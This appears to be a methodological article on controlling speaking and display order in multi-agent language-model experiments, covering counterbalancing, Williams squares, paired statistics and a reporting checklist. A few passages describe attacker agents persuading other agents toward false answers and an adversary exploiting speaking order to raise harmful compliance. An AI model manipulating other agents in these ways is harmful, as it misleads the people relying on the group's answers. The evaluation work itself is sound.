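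Checking whether results change with the order cannot catch a mistake that the system makes in every order. Adding more judges may not catch it either, because their errors can be correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in panels built from one Qwen3 model. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, five judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to only 1.04 independent judges. Panels of MiniMax models had lower correlations, of 0.66 to 0.71, but even at 0.68 five judges are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. To find these mistakes, a developer also has to send the reviewer a random sample of the cases whose results did not change with the order.

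## How to randomise and counterbalance order in an experiment

An evaluator may want to know how a group performs on average over all speaking orders, in the one order that users will get, or in the worst order. The three answers can differ a lot. Suppose three agents receive harmful requests, and agent C has the job of checking for harm. These are invented harmful compliance rates for the six orders:

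| Order | ABC | BAC | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% | 13% | 13% |

If the developer always uses the order ABC, the rate for users is 5%, and the evaluator should test only that order. If the script shuffles the agents for every request, the rate for users is the average, 9%. The worst rate, 13%, matters if the developer may rearrange the agents later, or if an attacker can influence who speaks first.

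The worst order's rate is the hardest to measure, because the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy results. If all six orders had a true rate of 9% and the evaluator tried each on 100 requests, the highest result would average about 13%. Rerunning the apparent worst order on new requests gives an estimate without this bias.

### Mirrored, complete and random orders

The simplest design runs every question in one order and again in reverse. With two agents, this covers both possible orders. With three, B is in the middle in both ABC and CBA, so the experiment can't measure how position affects B.

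Xu and colleagues used a variant in which two weak agents keep their sequence and a strong agent moves from one end to the other. The strong agent's influence was about 80% when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Adding the order with the strong agent in the middle would help explain the drop, because different explanations predict different results:

| What lowers the strong agent's influence | Predicted influence in the middle |
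|---|---|
| Speaking directly after a weak agent | 59% |
| Every weak agent that speaks earlier, by the same amount each | 69% |
| Two weak agents speaking earlier, but not one | 80% |

Statisticians draw similar distinctions in "order-of-addition" experiments, in which researchers vary the order of ingredients or treatments. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) cites an early example from Ronald Fisher, about a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into her cup first. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2021) compares models based on each item's position, on which items come before it, and on which item is next to it.

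A complete design runs every question in every possible order. This is easier with language models than with people, because a model can take the same question in six orders without remembering the first five, while a person who has already judged a debate can't judge it afresh with the speakers reversed. Researchers who use human judges can instead show the two orders to different people, as long as both groups get the same debate topics. The experiment with detective stories did not do this, so its order effect could have come from the stories.

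When there are too many orders to run, a script can draw them at random, either once per conversation or again for every round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per conversation | BCA | BCA | BCA |
| One draw per round | BCA | ACB | CAB |

Drawing the order once per conversation suits a study of speaking order, because each agent keeps its position and any advantage can build up. Drawing a new order every round suits a study in which order is only a nuisance, because it evens out the positions within each conversation. A small side effect is that an agent sometimes takes two consecutive turns, as A does in the second row when it ends round 1 and opens round 2. With three agents, this happens at a third of the boundaries between rounds on average.

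Drawing the order independently for each conversation can leave an experiment unbalanced. Over 60 conversations, A would open 20 on average, but any number from 13 to 27 would be unsurprising. A researcher can avoid this by counterbalancing, which here means using each of the six orders exactly ten times and assigning them to the questions at random.

The same methods work for display order. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents playing lawmakers each write a position without reading anyone else's, and a mediator model then receives the positions in random order. The shuffle therefore changes only the order in which the mediator sees them.

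### Rotations and what they leave out

A Latin square is a set of orders in which every agent appears once in every position. The simplest is a rotation, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Kikuta used one for the travel-planning meetings.

A rotation does not balance who follows whom:

| Order | Who speaks directly after whom |
|---|---|
| ABC | B after A, C after B |
| BCA | C after B, A after C |
| CAB | A after C, B after A |

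B speaks directly after A in two of the three orders, and A never speaks directly after B. If A is unusually persuasive, B is at a greater disadvantage than C, and the rotation cannot reveal this.

The problem is worse when the agents speak for several rounds. ABC then becomes ABCABC, and BCA becomes BCABCA. From the second turn onwards, each agent always speaks after the same agent in all three orders, and only the starting point differs. Reid and colleagues suggest rotating the order of contributions to test whether a group is prone to groupthink. A rotation would show whether the opening speaker matters, but it could miss an agent that always defers to the one before it.

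Adding the three mirror images, CBA, ACB and BAC, solves the problem for three agents, and the six orders together are the complete design.

### Williams squares

With four agents, it is possible to balance both things in only four orders:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

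Every agent speaks once in every position and directly follows every other agent once. Orders 1 and 3 are mirror images, as are orders 2 and 4, so each agent speaks before each of the others in half of the orders.

The design is named after Williams, whose 1949 paper *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* deals with experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material. In these experiments, one treatment can still be acting when the next begins, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls a carryover effect. The equivalent in a debate is the influence of one agent's message on the next agent.

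*StochasT* (2026) uses an equivalent square (1234, 2413, 3142, 4321) to order the turns of a conversation when testing a model. The square spreads carryover from one turn to the next evenly, so that no turn benefits from always following an easy one. Carryover still occurs in every run, although the paper describes the square as eliminating it.

Debates often last several rounds, which weakens the guarantee because the first speaker of each new round follows the last speaker of the previous one. If the agents repeat each of the four orders above for four rounds, A speaks directly after C seven times but directly after B only four times, because order 1 ends with C and starts again with A. Using all 24 orders avoids this imbalance.

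Agents also read every earlier message, not only the last one. In the square above, A speaks third only once, after B and C. If A does badly there, the square cannot show whether the cause was the third position or those two predecessors. Williams also described larger designs that balance all the preceding treatments, provided that their effects simply add up. The table shows how many orders each design needs:

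| Design | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3 | 4 | 5 | position |
| Williams square or pair of squares | 6 | 4 | 10 | position and direct predecessor |
| Larger Williams design | 6 | 12 | 20 | position and all predecessors, if their effects add up |
| All orders | 6 | 24 | 120 | everything, including combinations of predecessors |

The more items an experiment has, the more a Williams square reduces the number of orders needed. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave models ten therapeutic frameworks, which can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders, but a Williams square needed only ten of them. The researchers ran each order three times on each of 15 cases, and used the same orders for all 16 models so that no model had an easier set. Sailer, in *williams {crossdes}*, documents a free function for the programming language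 R that generates these squares for any number of treatments.

A statistical model can also predict the results of some untested orders. The model in *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) gives each pair of items one number, which measures how much the result changes when the first item comes before the second. This number can shrink as the two items get further apart. Five agents form ten pairs, so the experimenter estimates 11 numbers, one for each pair plus the average, instead of a separate result for each of the 120 possible orders. The model assumes that the effects of the pairs add up. If a strong agent holds out against one opponent but gives way to two who agree, that assumption fails and the model will predict the untested orders badly.

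### Varying speaking order and display order separately

In an ordinary sequential debate, speaking order and display order change together. To separate them, a researcher can cross them, which means running every combination. The table gives the influence of a strong agent S in a team with two weak ones:

| | S's message first in each round's list | S's message last in each round's list |
|---|---|---|
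| S speaks first | 80% | 87% |
| S speaks last | 52% | 59% |

The 80% and 59% are rounded averages from Xu and colleagues, whose two conditions fill opposite corners of the table. The other two figures are invented. In this example, speaking first adds 28 points and being last in the list adds 7, so the ordinary transcripts show a gap of 21. If the invented figures were 73% and 66% instead, speaking first would add 14 points and being last in the list would subtract 7, but the gap would still be 21. Telling the two effects apart therefore requires the two missing conditions.

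In round 1, display order can vary only for the third speaker, because the first has nothing to read and the second has only one message. From round 2 on, it can vary for every speaker. The script should keep each speaker's own earlier message in a fixed place, since moving it could change how readily the speaker repeats itself.

Shuffled messages can also confuse a reader, because a reply may appear above the argument it answers. It helps to label each message with its author and turn number, and to add a note that the list may be out of sequence. The note has to appear in all four conditions, including those where the list is chronological, because otherwise its effect would be mixed with the effect of display order.

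In a simultaneous protocol, the researcher can vary only the display order within a round. Researchers also cannot change the speaking order while keeping the messages the same. Rearranging finished messages tests display order, even if it is labelled as a change of speaker.

The decision rule should not depend on who speaks last, so the experiment needs a majority vote or a judge. Using a judge also reduces the number of debates needed. Three agents can hold one debate in each of the six speaking orders, and the judge can read each transcript in six display orders, which gives 36 combinations of speaking and display order from six debates.

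Some agents' roles fix part of the speaking order. A reviewer, for example, has to come after the writer whose draft it reviews. With four agents, only 12 of the 24 possible orders meet this condition, and only those are worth running. An ordinary Latin square would include some of the other 12. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) develops models for experiments in which some items must come before others or stay together in a group.

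### Comparing orders on the same questions

Questions differ in difficulty far more than orders usually do, so an analysis should compare the orders question by question. Suppose a group debates 200 questions in two orders:

| | Right in order 2 | Wrong in order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in order 1 | 130 | 20 |
| Wrong in order 1 | 10 | 40 |

The group scores 75% in order 1 and 70% in order 2, but 170 of the questions came out the same way in both orders and don't help show which order is better. A paired analysis, which works with the differences on each question, gives the 5-point difference a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 2.7 points. An analysis that treats the two orders as unrelated samples gives 4.5 points, and would need almost three times as many questions for the same precision. Even with pairing, the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs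 from just below zero to about 10 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practical, and the same method extends to more than two orders. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests at once whether several conditions differ on shared questions. With two conditions, it is equivalent to the paired test.

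Starting with one overall test is safer than comparing every pair of orders. Twenty-four orders make 276 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 14 of them would look significant even if order had no effect. For researchers who need the individual comparisons, *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluations, corrects for the total number of comparisons, including any the researcher might have left out of the paper.

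### Questions and models as clusters

Ten runs of the same question are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a group debates 100 questions ten times each and is right in 80% of the 1,000 debates. If the debates were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points. If the group always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add nothing and the standard error is 4 points. Real cases fall in between. *evalci* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their repeats, when it estimates uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

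Models and question sets form clusters as well. The 40 combinations of team and question set that Xu and colleagues tested, for example, include only four question sets. Their published averages allow a rough calculation of how much this matters:

| Unit of analysis | Gain in accuracy, strong agent first | Gain in influence, strong agent first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 combinations | 2.3 points (1.4 to 3.3) | 21.0 points (16.8 to 25.2) |
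| 4 question sets | 2.3 points (−0.2 to 4.9) | 21.0 points (2.8 to 39.2) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals. The second row is the one to use for predicting results on a new kind of question, and its estimates are much less certain. The effect on influence passes this stricter test, but the effect on accuracy narrowly fails it. Adding question sets would reduce the uncertainty more than adding teams, which would help little, because the effect on influence ranged from 8 points on the algebra problems to 36 on SuperGPQA.

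Xu and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each question set and each team its own baseline. The baselines account for some sets being harder than others. To account for order mattering more on some sets than on others, the model must also let the effect of order vary between sets.

### When the experiment tests something other than order

Many experiments test a treatment, such as a new prompt, with only one speaking order. The treatment may work in that order but not in others, and Xu and colleagues left open whether this is true of their personality prompts.

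Running the treatment in two orders can show whether its effect depends on order, but only if the analysis compares the two effects directly. Suppose a prompt raises accuracy by 3 points in one order and by 2 points in the other, each with a standard error of 1.4. The difference between the effects is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.0 if the two estimates are independent, so the experiment provides no evidence that the prompt's effect depends on order. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that does not show that the prompt works in only one order. The experiment also cannot rule out a difference of several points, because detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting the treatment effect itself.

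### How much orders differ by chance

An average over orders can hide large differences between them, so a report should also give the spread. The simplest measure is the range, the highest result minus the lowest, but a raw range can be badly misleading.

Suppose a group approves 80% of cases regardless of speaking order, and a researcher tries each of 24 orders on 100 different cases. Each approval rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The highest and lowest of 24 such rates differ on average by about 3.9 standard errors, or about 16 points, so the researcher would see a range such as 72% to 88% even though order has no effect.

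The chance range grows with the number of orders and shrinks with the number of cases:

| Cases per order | 6 orders | 24 orders | 120 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 16 points | 21 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 8 points | 10 points |
| 5,760 | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |

Bajaj and colleagues ran 5,760 credit applications in each order, so their range of 21.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B is about ten times the range expected from chance. With 100 applications per order, the same range would have been only slightly larger than expected from chance. The table also shows that it can be unfair to compare ranges based on different numbers of orders, such as their 24 for Llama and eight for Qwen, because more orders give more opportunities for an extreme result.

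Using the same cases in every order makes the chance range smaller, because an easy case is easy in every order. A researcher can estimate this range by shuffling the order labels within each case thousands of times and recalculating the range each time. The researcher can also run one order twice and measure how much the results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model to measure how large a difference its method produces when there is no real one.

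The standard deviation across orders is a better measure than the range because it does not automatically grow with the number of orders, and chance variation is easy to subtract from it. If the results from 24 orders have a standard deviation of 5 points and each result has a standard error of 4, the estimated standard deviation due to order is √(5² − 4²) = 3 points.

### Three published designs

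Order could have affected the results of the three experiments below, although none of them was mainly about order. A small change to each script would have helped.

In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with one or three attackers among them arguing for a false answer. A script reshuffled the speaking order in every round, but it used the same 16 shuffles in every conversation. The attackers were always the first agents on the unshuffled list, so they spoke at the same points in all runs with the same number of attackers.

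The study ran 2,574 conversations (143 questions, six models and three group types), all with the same speaking schedule. With one attacker, 44.8% of the other agents ended up giving the false answer in private, but that figure might have been different if the attacker had spoken earlier or later in round 1. Over 16 random rounds, an attacker's average position would usually be close to the middle. Its position in round 1 is a single draw, though, and five of the six models reached half of their final rate of false answers within one round. Running more conversations with the same schedule would not reduce this uncertainty, and the published confidence intervals leave it out because they come from resampling the questions.

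The attackers' personas were also fixed. A lone attacker was always Alice, a historian, and the other two were Bob, a scientist, and Carol, a journalist. A better script would draw a new schedule and new attackers for each question, then reuse them for all six models. This would keep the comparison between models fair and require no extra model calls.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss political topics in a simultaneous protocol. From round 2 on, each agent read other agents' latest messages in a fixed order. In the fully connected groups, each agent read messages from all 24 others, so if the list followed the agents' numbers, every other agent read agent 25's message last each time.

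The researchers found that opinions converged more in groups than when the same agents reconsidered alone. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still took a side ended on the same one. A fixed list could have contributed to this convergence. If late messages have more influence, a shared list draws all the agents towards the same few authors, whereas a separate shuffle for each reader would draw them towards different ones. Only three random seeds set the order of the agents, so the 36 combinations of model, topic and seed used at most three different orders.

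One remedy that Fadel and colleagues tested addresses order by having each agent answer twice, once with the arguments for one side listed first and once with the other side's first. The agent's opinion changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two shifts. Groups with this remedy kept more varied opinions, but the remedy also removed names, merged similar messages and brought back neglected arguments. Running the original groups with shuffled lists and no other change would show how much of the convergence came from the order of the list.

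Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders in their political debates, then ran the main experiments with the neutral agent speaking first, the Republican second and the Democrat third. This put the two partisans in unequal positions. The Democrat always answered the Republican within a round, and from the second round on, the neutral agent always spoke directly after the Democrat.

One main finding was that neutral agents tended to side with Democrats. The researchers suggest that the models themselves lean that way, which may well be right, but speaking order could also have produced some of the pattern. They could have checked this without running more debates by having the Republican speak second in five of each experiment's ten debates and the Democrat second in the other five, with the neutral agent still first.

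### A reporting checklist

A report on an experiment with several agents should include:

- **The target:** whether the main result is for the average order, the deployed order or the worst order.
- **The orders:** every speaking order used, the number of runs in each, and how the researchers chose them. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* generated its plan from a published random seed and recorded digital fingerprints of the prompt template and the cases, so that others can trace each run.
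- **The draws:** whether the script drew a new order for each question, conversation or round, and which models or conditions shared the same draws.
- **The display:** how the script listed earlier messages, where it put each reader's own, and whether all readers got the same list.
- **The decision:** who or what settled the result, and whether that changed with the speaking order.
- **Fixed pairings:** any model, role or persona that always had the same position or the same predecessor.
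- **The comparison:** differences between orders on the same questions, with standard errors that allow for repeated questions and shared models.
- **The spread:** the result for each order, next to the spread that chance alone would produce.
- **The treatment:** if the experiment tested one, its effect in each order and a direct test of the difference.
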